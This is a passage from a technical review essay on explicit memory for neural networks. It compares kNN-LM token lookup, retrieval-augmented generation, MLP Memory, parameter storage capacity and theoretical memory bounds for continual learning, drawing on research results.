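Khandelwal and colleagues looked at cases where the memory did much better than the model, found names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, and concluded that explicit memory is especially useful for rare patterns. Examples chosen because the memory did well cannot show that it helps with rare tokens on average. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still credits kNN-LM with substantially better predictions of rare tokens.

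Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured the average benefit of adding a memory of Wikipedia to GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's developers had left Wikipedia out of its training text, so the memory added new information. On the standard division of WikiText-103 into memory and test text, the memory lowered perplexity by 25%, from 14.37 to 10.74. The researchers then made a second division, with test documents chosen for having many words and phrases that occur only once, and the memory lowered perplexity by 9%, from 17.30 to 15.68.

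They next sorted the test tokens by how often each appears in the memory. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 records, the memory gave the correct token a lower average probability than the model did, so mixing the two made the average prediction worse. The gap was widest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 records. The table gives averages for four tokens, and the last column is calculated with their mixing weight of 0.25.

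| Token | Records in the memory | Searches that found it | Memory | Model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| song | 67,141 | 99% | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.447 |
| recommendation | 966 | 57% | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.236 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 52% | 0.029 | 0.320 | 0.247 |
| intoxicated | 5 | 60% | 0.137 | 0.518 | 0.423 |

The main problem is that the search often misses rare tokens. With 1,024 neighbours, it missed the correct token more than half the time when that token had fewer than ten records. Even a perfect search would find at most six records for "FreeBSD", and the other 1,018 neighbours would count towards other tokens. Retrieving fewer neighbours brings in fewer records of other tokens but makes a miss more likely. No number of neighbours that the researchers tried solved the problem.

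Records of rare tokens are also more unevenly scattered, and for most tokens with fewer than ten records, the nearest other record carries a different token. For one passage about FreeBSD, an operating system, the three closest records had the values "the", "Perl" and "a". This is another case of outvoting, and it affects rare records from the day they enter the memory.

Compression also contributes to the harm to rare tokens. Nishida and colleagues compressed the stored vectors with product quantization and found larger errors for rare tokens, probably because common tokens dominate the sample from which the method learns its typical vector pieces. However, the correlation between a token's compression error and its benefit from the memory was only −0.20, so compression looks like a lesser cause. The harm to rare tokens need not contradict the finding that approximate search improves perplexity,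 because common tokens make up most of any text and can improve while rare ones get worse.

One weakness of the study is that Nishida and colleagues averaged the probabilities directly, while perplexity is based on their geometric mean, which very low probabilities reduce sharply. Suppose a rare name occurs twice in the test text. The model gives it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001, and the memory gives it 0.2 and 0.4. The memory has the lower direct average, 0.30 against the model's 0.40. But mixing them with a weight of 0.25 on the memory gives 0.65 and 0.10, and the perplexity on the two tokens falls from 35 to 4. The researchers acknowledge the difference and expect similar trends from both measures, and the smaller gain on the test set with more rare words is consistent with that. They also used only GPT-2 models.

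A rare fact need not involve a rare token, since the answer may be a common year or surname. Nishida and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the test tokens by how rare the preceding words were, and found that the memory had no special advantage after rare phrases either. For lookup of single tokens, the averages do not support the belief that explicit memory helps most with rare facts, which rests on selected examples.

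In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) tested whether models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. On relative clauses with low-frequency words, GPT-2 XL chose correctly 41% of the time alone and 70% with a memory. With high-frequency words, the memory raised its accuracy from 89% to 95%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 48 percentage points to 25. The retrieved sentences helped mainly when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Similar meaning alone mostly did not help.

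This does not overturn the earlier result, because a memory can help a model judge the grammar around a rare word without helping it predict the word. Liu and Kim also report a configuration that they chose because it generally helped with low-frequency items, so their results may overstate the method's benefit. Still, their experiment shows that the search can help with rare words when it finds something other than the word itself.

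### Better perplexity, but not better answers

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether a memory that lowers a model's perplexity also makes it write better. The memory lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 small from 14.8 to 12.6. They gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150. Automatic measures of quality showed no consistent improvement. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the one written without the memory 51% of the time. This sample is too small to reveal a small difference, but it does rule out a dramatic one.

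Wang and colleagues found that the memory raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases. Perplexity still improved because the gains were much larger than the losses. At a mixing weight of 0.25, the memory can cut a token's probability by at most a quarter, but a good match can multiply it many times over. When the model generates a long passage, however, many slightly worse token choices can cancel out a few much better ones. The memory's predictions also became less certain, relative to the model's, as the passage grew. The researchers suggest that the model's own writing resembles the human text in the memory less and less, which makes the matches worse.

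Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested larger models, with seven or eight billion parameters, in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. One memory held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. The first memory lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 8% for Llama 2 but only 4% for the stronger Llama 3. The mathematics memory raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 11.33, so records on the wrong subject can make a model's predictions worse.

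Geng and colleagues report that memories generally helped on simple tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. But most changes with the first memory were within about a point in either direction, and one of the larger gains in sentiment classification came from the mathematics textbooks. When they examined an example of this gain, they found that the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review, and they call the success coincidental.

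On tasks that need reasoning, the plain models usually did better. Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the first memory, and its score on hard science questions fell from 41.8% to 38.3%. Losses were smaller for the newer models. The errors are instructive:

- Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model answered Tesco, which is correct. The memory contained sentences in which "supermarket giant" came before "Asda", and the combined system answered Asda.
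- Asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the plain model answered 11. The memory returned numbers that had followed phrases such as "a total completion time of", and the combined system answered 10.
- Asked for an actor who had appeared in two particular television series, the memory returned actors from only one of them.

In each case the search found text that was similar in form, but a better search would not have been enough. Geng and colleagues built memories that included the test questions with their answers, so the correct answer was always among the neighbours. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions from web searches, Llama 3's perplexity fell from 113 to 9, but its score rose only from 23.6% to 46.4%. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one passage, Llama 3's score rose from 25.1% to 49.9%.

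The way kNN-LM combines its two sources explains part of this. The memory usually concentrates its probability on one token. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) found that retrieved neighbours put at least 95% of the probability on one token at 87% of positions in a Wikipedia sample, compared with 22% for the language model. According to *Memory Decoder* (2025), better models make this worse, with the top token receiving about 50% of the memory's probability with GPT-2 small and 93% with GPT-2 Large.

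Suppose the model gives Tesco a probability of 0.5 and Asda 0.3, and the memory gives Asda 1. With a weight of 0.25 on the memory, the combined probabilities are 0.475 for Asda and 0.375 for Tesco. At this weight, a memory that gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 changes the model's output whenever the model favours its own answer over that one by less than a third. At any weight above a half, it always does. A low weight protects the model's correct answers, but it also prevents a correct memory from fixing a mistake to which the model gives a high probability.

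Using the memory only when it helps could give much better predictions. Xu and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of the model and the memory for each token would have given a perplexity of 14.2 instead of 19.2. This is an upper limit on the improvement, because their calculation used the correct token to make the choice.

### Letting the model read what it finds

Like a language model with a nearest-neighbour memory, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system keeps its weights fixed and learns by adding records. The difference is that RAG searches for whole passages and copies them into the model's context before the model answers.

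| | kNN-LM | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| A record holds | A hidden state and the next token | A passage of text, often with a feature vector |
| The system searches | Before every token | Typically once per question |
| The results affect | The final probabilities | Everything the model computes after reading them |
| A new language model requires | New records | No new records, if the search uses a separate encoder |

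A model that reads the retrieved passages can notice that one about a "supermarket giant" does not establish which chain is largest, or combine one passage about each television series. Gemini had the same advantage over a simple vote when it read the labels of neighbouring photos. The agent memories that failed on similar user requests also relied on a model reading the retrieved text, so reading does not prevent retrieval collisions.

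RAG also needs far less space than kNN-LM. For about one sixty-fourth of English Wikipedia, Han and colleagues needed 570 GiB for kNN-LM records with uncompressed vectors, but only 5 GiB for RAG's text and keyword index.

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, present RAG as continual learning without weight updates. Their system, HippoRAG 2, addresses questions whose answers are spread over several passages. It works in five steps:

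1. A language model extracts short statements from each passage, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello".
2. The system builds a graph that links the people, places and things in these statements to one another and to the passages that mention them. It also links near-synonyms.
3. When a question arrives, an encoder finds the closest statements, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones.
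4. A version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages, spreads scores through the graph from the remaining statements and from passages that resemble the question.
5. The language model reads the highest-scoring passages and answers.

If someone asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in, an ordinary search finds the passage about Hort but not the one about Montebello, where he was born. The question doesn't mention Montebello, but the graph connects the two passages.

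The researchers tested this on seven sets of questions, with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the reader. The scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones.

| Search method | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 32.5 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Keywords | 59.0 | 49.9 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 47.7 |
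| Best text encoder | 61.9 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 61.5 | 57.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary passage retrieval, which raised the average by 18.6 points. The graph added another 2.8, mostly because of 2Wiki, whose questions need several passages. On the sets with known supporting passages, HippoRAG 2's top five results included 78.2% of those passages, compared with 73.4% for the best encoder.

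On PopQA, which asks about less common people and things, retrieval raised the score by more than 23 points. Explicit memory can therefore help with rare facts, provided that the model reads the retrieved passages. A model that reads needs only one good passage about an obscure politician, while a handful of records has little influence in a vote among 1,024 neighbours. The experiments also differ in their models and measures, so they do not isolate the effect of reading.

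Organising a memory can also make its results much worse. LightRAG, another system that builds a graph from the text, averaged 6.6, far below the model with no retrieval. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute such systems' weakness on factual questions to errors in the text that language models add to the collection. HippoRAG 2, by contrast, uses its graph only to find the original passages.

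These scores come from fixed collections, most with about 4,000 to 12,000 passages. They show that a model can use knowledge it was never trained on, but they do not show that its answers stay correct as a collection grows for years. A less favourable test by Han and colleagues used a keyword search over all of Wikipedia and a smaller reader, Mistral 7B. Retrieval raised the share of exactly correct answers by less than a percentage point on PopQA and HotpotQA, and lowered it by 5.4 points on three sets of general questions. Passage retrieval evidently needs a good search and a capable reader.

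### What is in use in 2026

RAG has become the usual choice. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called it the de facto method of continual learning for language models in commercial use, and Han and colleagues still described it as widely used in November 2026. RAG becomes more attractive as language models improve, because stronger models make better use of the retrieved text, whereas the benefit of kNN-LM tends to shrink.

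Token-level lookup is still used in more specialised roles. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a kNN-LM memory to trace a particular number or name in an answer back to the words in the source that support it. It was 11–23% more accurate than earlier methods on two tests of this task. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses a kNN-LM memory to help detect machine-written text, by making a small model's predictions resemble those of the model that may have written the text.

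*The COUNT* (2026) revives the lookup in a simpler form. Its table lists the most frequent continuations of short word sequences, and the system finds entries by exact match instead of nearest-neighbour search. It adds these continuations to the model's input rather than to its final probabilities, so the network can weigh them against the rest of the text.

Other researchers train a network to replace the nearest-neighbour search. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a small network to imitate the retrieved distributions, citing slow lookups and the nearly 500 GB that a kNN-LM memory of WikiText-103 can occupy. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also train networks on such distributions, so the stored records are needed only during training.

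## Exchanging stored records for parameters

### Larger encoders need fewer records

A larger encoder can make up for a smaller memory. Geirhos and colleagues measured this exchange by testing three sizes of DINOv2 with different numbers of stored ImageNet photos. The three encoders reached similar accuracy with the memory sizes below. The last column adds the number of encoder parameters to the number of values in the stored vectors.

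| Encoder | Parameters | Records | Numbers per record | Stored numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 1.28 million | 384 | 492 million | 513 million |
| Base | 86 million | about 150,000 | 768 | 115 million | 201 million |
| Large | 300 million | about 70,000 | 1,024 | 72 million | 372 million |

The base encoder has the smallest total of parameters and stored numbers. Going from small to base adds 65 million parameters but removes 377 million stored numbers. Going from base to large adds 214 million parameters, which is more than the base encoder's whole memory, so no reduction in records could have offset it. The vectors also get longer, which cancels part of the saving from storing fewer records.

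Medium-sized encoders are not always the best choice, because one encoder can serve several memories, such as one for birds and another for fungi. With ten collections of this size, the base encoder and its memories would need 1.24 billion numbers, compared with 1.02 billion for the large encoder and its memories. The large encoder would also need fewer numbers in total for a single collection if a higher accuracy target required ten times as many records from each encoder.

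The total is also a poor guide to how much computation the system needs. DINOv2 cuts a photo 224 pixels wide and high into 256 patches and uses nearly all its weights on each patch. A stored number is used in only one multiplication per photo, even in an exact search. The small encoder therefore needs about 5.4 billion multiplications to encode a photo and 0.5 billion to search its memory, while the large one needs about 77 billion and 0.07 billion. The system with the small encoder has the largest total but needs the fewest multiplications, about a thirteenth as many as the system with the large encoder.

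It also needs 18 times as many labelled photos. If an expert has to identify every bird, the labelling may cost more than the computing. The count leaves out encoder training and is based on stored numbers and weights being the same size, although engineers can often compress stored vectors heavily.

The record counts are approximate and come from one dataset, so the exact totals matter less than the pattern.

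### Training a network to imitate the search

*MLP Memory* replaces the stored records with network weights. The researchers start with a kNN-LM memory, which holds one record for each token of a text. For each position in the text, they search for the nearest records, excluding that position's own record, and save the resulting next-token probabilities. A separate network then learns to produce these probabilities directly from the language model's hidden state. This network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers without attention, and its main version has a billion parameters.

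The loss for one position is

L = α Σ p_kNN(y) ln[p_kNN(y) / p_MLP(y)] − (1 − α) ln p_MLP(w)

where w is the token that actually came next and α is 0.4. The first term is 0 when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The second is the ordinary loss for training a language model.

Suppose the text reads "the robin was eating", the next word is "worms", and the search gives "worms" 0.6 and "insects" 0.4. Ordinary training would push the probability of "worms" towards 1. The combined loss is lowest when the network gives "worms" 0.84 and "insects" 0.16, so the network also learns that some similar passages continued with "insects". After training, the system mixes the network's predictions with the language model's, as kNN-LM does with its search results, and no longer needs the records.

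According to the paper, records for 5 billion tokens take 40 TB, while the network takes 4 GB. Nearly all of the 40 TB consists of vectors computed from the text, which itself would take only about 20 GB at a typical four bytes per token, so the 10,000-fold compression is less dramatic than it sounds. The kNN-LM in the speed test already used vectors shortened from 4,096 numbers to 256, which would reduce the 40 TB to about 2.5 TB.

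The system is much faster even than that shortened version. It produced its first token 5.6 times faster than kNN-LM and 2.5 times faster than a RAG system that read five passages. Its speed does not depend on how much text the network learned from.

The researchers tested two language models on five sets of questions, with Wikipedia as the source for every method. The table gives average scores.

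| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Further training of the language model on the text | 29.7 | 30.5 |
| kNN-LM | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| RAG | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| MLP Memory | 35.4 | 36.1 |

It is surprising that a network trained to imitate the search did better than the search itself. This may be partly because the network also learned from the true next tokens. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers tuned the network's mixing weight for each task but fixed kNN-LM's at 0.1.

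MLP Memory's lead over RAG depends partly on one question set, Natural Questions, where RAG lowered Llama 2's score from 23.2 to 14.6. That drop suggests a weak search or a weak reader. On the other four sets, RAG and MLP Memory both averaged 37.5 with Llama 2, but MLP Memory led by 38.8 to 36.1 with Mistral.

Replacing the stored records with a network loses most of what makes a memory easy to maintain. To add an article, an engineer has to retrain the network, which may damage what it learned before. Nobody can remove an article by deleting its records, or look up which passage led to an answer. Training the network took as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole text once, and the records had to exist before it could begin. The method therefore suits a large body of text that rarely changes.

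### Bits per parameter and bits per record

Researchers have measured how much information a parameter can hold. Dividing the size of a record by that figure gives an estimate of how many parameters would replace the record, but the estimate may be unreliable.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random from lists of known length. A choice among 200 cities carries log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a person's facts total about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The researchers then calculated how many bits a network must contain to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.

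Networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters could hold the facts about roughly 3.7 million people. But the training text had to present each fact 1,000 times, whereas a stored record needs only one presentation. With 100 presentations, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless material, capacity for the useful facts fell by another factor of 20.

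Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on strings of random tokens, which can only be memorised. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits it takes to encode a string using the network's predictions. If there are 1,024 equally likely tokens, each takes 10 bits. If the trained network gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding it takes only 2 bits, so the network has memorised 8. They enlarged the dataset until the total memorised stopped rising and took that maximum as the network's capacity.

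They found that models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the space for each parameter increased storage by only 9%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. The figure evidently depends on the material and the training, so no single figure can be used to convert stored records into parameters.

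Using any of these figures to convert whole records greatly overestimates the parameters needed. Each ImageNet record in Geirhos and colleagues' memory contains 1,024 32-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, replacing one record would take 16,384 parameters, and replacing the whole memory would take 21 billion. Yet a linear probe with about a million parameters is more accurate than that memory.

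A stored record takes up much more space than the information it adds. Its label, one of 1,000 classes, carries about 10 bits. The rest is an address that the encoder computes from the photo so that the search can find the label. Memorizing all 1.28 million labels would take about 12.8 million bits, or 6.4 million parameters at 2 bits each. Classifying new photos can take even fewer parameters, because a model can learn a rule that separates warblers from sparrows without memorizing the label of every photo.

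Capacity becomes a limit when there is no rule to learn, as with phone numbers. It also limits MLP Memory, which has one parameter for every five tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.7 bits per token. Even text on which a language model has a perplexity of 8 contains 3 bits per token that the model can't predict. The network must therefore discard most of the detail in the text, whereas the stored records keep every token.

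### How much memory a continual learner needs

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) proved in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that no method can, in general, keep learning new tasks with a fixed amount of memory. Exchanging stored records for parameters therefore does not, in general, avoid the growth of memory.

In this setting, a learner receives k tasks in turn. Each task is a source of examples labelled 0 or 1, and the learner may draw as many as it likes before moving on. It then carries m bits forward to the next task, including everything it has learned, whether stored as weights, records or anything else. At the end it must produce one classifier with an error of at most ε on every task. Some rule in a known family is correct on all the tasks, so they never contradict one another.

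Let b be the number of bits needed to describe one example. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Then there are families for which any learner needs at least

m ≥ constant × k d b / ε

bits. Twice as many tasks need twice as much memory.

Keeping a sample of examples from each task takes almost exactly this much memory. By a standard result, about d/ε examples are enough to learn one task, apart from logarithmic factors. If each example takes b bits, the samples for k tasks take k d b / ε bits. Storing examples is therefore close to the best that any learner can do in the worst case. This result supports storing examples in general, not nearest-neighbour voting in particular, because the learner may fit any rule to the stored examples.

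The proof models learning as a game with three players. Alice sees the early tasks and sends one message to Bob. Bob sees the last task and sends one message to Charlie, who has to label one test example. The messages stand for the learner's memory, so if the game requires long messages, the learner requires a large memory.

The simplest version has a row of numbered boxes. Alice knows one box with the label 1, and Bob knows which half of the others have the label 0. Charlie gets the number of either Alice's box or one of Bob's and must give its label. He can succeed if Alice passes on a clue about her box, or if Bob describes his whole set, which takes about as many bits as there are boxes.

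The full game contains k × d such rows, and Charlie's question concerns only one. Alice does not know which, so a short message from her gives almost no information about that row, and Bob must then send the long description. Each row in the proof is k × d boxes long, so either Alice or Bob has to send on the order of k × d bits. A more elaborate game, with lines in a grid instead of boxes, adds the factor b.

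The game includes Charlie because it would be too easy with only Alice and Bob. Bob could build his classifier from his entire dataset without penalty. Since he must pass the classifier on to Charlie, the classifier itself has to fit into memory.

The bound does not hold if the learner can make several passes over the whole sequence of tasks. With c passes, the factor k/ε shrinks to about (k/ε)^(2/c), apart from slower-growing factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error of 10%, k/ε is 10,000. Four passes reduce it to 100 and eight reduce it to 10. With about 37 passes it is less than 2, so the learner needs little more memory than for one task. On each pass the learner trains a simple classifier, giving more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and at the end it combines their votes.

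This exception helps only if the old tasks come up again on their own. A wildlife app may benefit, for example, because people keep uploading photos of sparrows. If the learner can revisit old tasks only by storing their examples, the storage counts as memory, so there is no saving.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, had reached a related conclusion with a different argument. They call a learner optimal if its parameters pass some chosen test on every task so far. Suppose a model has a single parameter. The first task accepts values from 0 to 10 and the second accepts 4 to 12, so the learner may choose anything from 4 to 10. If it picks 5 and remembers only that, and a third task then accepts only 8 to 9, it cannot tell whether those values pass the earlier tests. An optimal learner must therefore remember every option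 that is still open, up to differences that no task could detect. The paper calls this perfect memory.

Their other claim is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. This claim deserves less weight. Their example is a linear model that must fit every data point within a fixed tolerance, and a learner that has kept the data can find such a model efficiently by linear programming. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng also point out that the earlier paper's memory bound is only about d × b bits, does not grow with the number of tasks, and applies only to learners whose answer must belong to the original family of rules.

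Some methods store more than the weights but less than the full data. Li, Wu and Braverman (2026), in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, studied two linear regression tasks learned in turn. Their method stores vectors describing the directions in which changing the weights would most harm the first task, and penalises changes in those directions during the second. Storing more vectors lowers the combined error on the two tasks, and the method can do about as well as training on both at once.

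None of these results shows that real memories must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The lower bound establishes that difficult families of tasks exist, and its proof builds one in which knowing the first task's boxes reveals nothing about the second's. Bird species have much more in common, so an encoder that already represents beaks, plumage and leg colour leaves less to learn about each new species, although the bound still applies to whatever the species do not share.

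*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives two simple calculations that make the difference concrete. For n independent yes-or-no facts, answering with an average error of δ requires at least

n × [1 + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)]

bits. With an error of 10%, that is 0.53 bits per fact, so a million unrelated facts need at least 530,000 bits however cleverly the system stores them. Facts that follow from a common rule can take far fewer.

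The second calculation accounts for demand. The lower bound requires good performance on every task, but users usually ask about some things much more than others. Suppose the i-th most popular fact attracts a share of questions proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1. If the system stores only the K most popular facts, the share of questions it can't answer is roughly proportional to K^(−(s−1)). Halving that share takes twice the memory when s = 2 and four times the memory when s = 1.5. A memory of fixed size can therefore serve most users well, although, as with eviction, it does worse on rare species.

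### The two stores compared

The table compares a store of separate records with a network that keeps learning by gradient updates. It draws partly on a similar comparison by Dorovatas and colleagues.

| Operation | Stored records | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | One pass through the encoder and one insertion | Many gradient updates, often with many repetitions of each fact |
| Reading | A search, whose cost grows with the number of records | A fixed cost, however much the network has learned |
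| Deleting | Remove the record and anything derived from it | No single place to delete from, so usually retraining or approximate unlearning |
| Generalizing | Only as far as the encoder's similarity reaches | Can learn rules and new features shared by many examples |
| Growing | Add storage in proportion to the records | Limited capacity, after which new learning displaces old |

The entry for writing has exceptions. Dorovatas and colleagues mention networks that can store an association in a single update, and other methods edit individual facts in a language model's weights. But edits can make a network fail long before it is full. According to results collected in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a method called MEMIT caused catastrophic forgetting in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, after about 1,400 edits made one after another. At a generous 50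 bits per fact, those edits contained 70,000 bits, while the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter is 12 billion bits. Pretraining had already used some of that capacity, but MEMIT could make 10,000 edits to the same model in one batch, so the forgetting came from making the edits one at a time.

Making more updates per write can also make up for a small store. The same paper cites an experiment in which a system compressed key-value pairs into eight vectors. With one update per write, it reproduced all the pairs when there were 4, but only 33% when there were 96. With five updates per write, it reproduced 88% of the 96.

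### Storing first and training later

Records are quick to write and parameters generalize better, so a system could store new material as records first and later train its weights on the part worth keeping. iNaturalist already stores users' photos and periodically trains on them. Adding a nearest-neighbour memory could let it identify a new species in the months before the next training run.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a language-model agent should save its experiences as records while it works, leaving its weights unchanged. In quiet periods, it should train its core model on these records, then compress or discard some of them. Dorovatas and colleagues expect less forgetting and less loss of plasticity because the weights would change rarely.

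They present this as a position to be tested and report no experiments. Updating the model rarely might help less than they expect, because each update has to incorporate more new information. But the store can also serve as a replay buffer during training. This works best if the store holds the original texts or pictures, because stored features can't be used to train the encoder to make new distinctions, and they go out of date when its weights change.

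*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that an agent should first test a lesson while it is still a record, when it is easy to correct, and train only on patterns that repeatedly prove right. If new evidence later contradicts what is in the weights, the agent should write that knowledge out as text again and correct it there. Training is most worthwhile for frequently used knowledge, because it has a high initial cost and then saves a little on every query. If training on a procedure costs $50 and saves a tenth of a cent in retrieved text per use, it pays for itself after 50,000 uses, provided the procedure hasn't changed by then.

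The paper also proposes a scaling law for memory in weights. It defines a load ratio,

ρ = I / (κM)

where I is the number of bits the memory must retain, M the number of parameters and κ the capacity of each, taken as about 2 bits. Below some critical ratio new learning should do little harm, and above it the network should start to overwrite old material. The critical ratio depends on the network and the method of writing.

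The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper's smooth curves for it are illustrations drawn from formulas with chosen constants. The key prediction is that networks of different sizes should follow the same curve once load is expressed as a ratio, which the paper acknowledges is untested. The MEMIT result also suggests that the method of writing can matter far more than the load.

The paper's own measurements concern memories stored as text. On questions about long conversations, letting the model read 2,048 tokens of memory instead of 512 raised its score by 3.8 points when the full history was available, but by only 0.9 when the memory held an eighth of it. Reading more therefore helped more when the memory was larger. In another test, an agent's memory raised its score by 3.2 points after 64 training conversations but lowered it by 11.6 after 256, although the memory was less than half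 full. Regularly merging and summarising the stored text halved its size, but the agent still did worse than without a memory. Training an agent's weights on such a store might make the damage permanent.

Among the measured systems, MLP Memory comes closest to moving a whole store of records into weights, but it does so only once. Two smaller studies from 2026 test parts of a process that would do this continually.

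In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) wrote facts about a simulated user directly into a small set of added weights. An assistant should remember a user's profession for years but forget what the user had for breakfast. Ordinary continual-learning methods could not do both. The best of them recalled 82% of the facts that were still valid, but never detected that a fact had expired.

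The researchers' solution gives weights some of the properties of records. The added weights form 32 columns, and each fact is stored in two of them, so there are 496 possible pairs. Each column fades at its own rate, with its weights multiplied by exp(−t/τ) after t days. If τ is 25 days, 37% of a memory's strength remains after 25 days and 5% after 75. A small controller network determines whether to store each fact, how strongly, and for how long.

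Averaged over five kinds of fact, the system answered 56% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for a retrieval system with similar computing resources and 42% for the best continual-learning method. Weights can therefore compete with stored records even at letting facts expire, but only with considerable added complexity. Facts are also not fully separated, because each location shares a column with 60 others and a new fact resets the fading rate of any column it uses. The main experiments used fixed sentence templates with invented placeholders, which makes matching a question to the right columns much easier than in real conversation.

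*Neural Subspace Reallocation* (Yoon, 2026) does the reverse and stores trained weights as records. The system keeps an image encoder frozen and trains a small set of added weights for each task. It then compresses these weights and saves them with a feature vector that describes the task. When a similar task arrives, the system finds the nearest stored task and starts from its weights. In a test with recurring tasks, it regained 97% of its original accuracy after an average of 1.3 training steps, compared with 13.3 without the store.

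The weights for each task take 0.29 MB. In the main experiment, a task covered 20 classes of CIFAR-100, or 10,000 training photos. Storing the features of those photos, at 512 numbers each, would take about 20 MB, or about 70 times as much space. Deleting a whole task is still easy with stored weights, but removing the influence of a single photo no longer is.

The best version that used the store to recognise returning tasks averaged 43.7% accuracy. In Bayle and colleagues' experiment, plain class means on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 reached 53.5% on the same 100 classes. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the class means for 20 classes would take only about 0.04 MB. Hybrids need to beat such simple baselines to justify their extra training.
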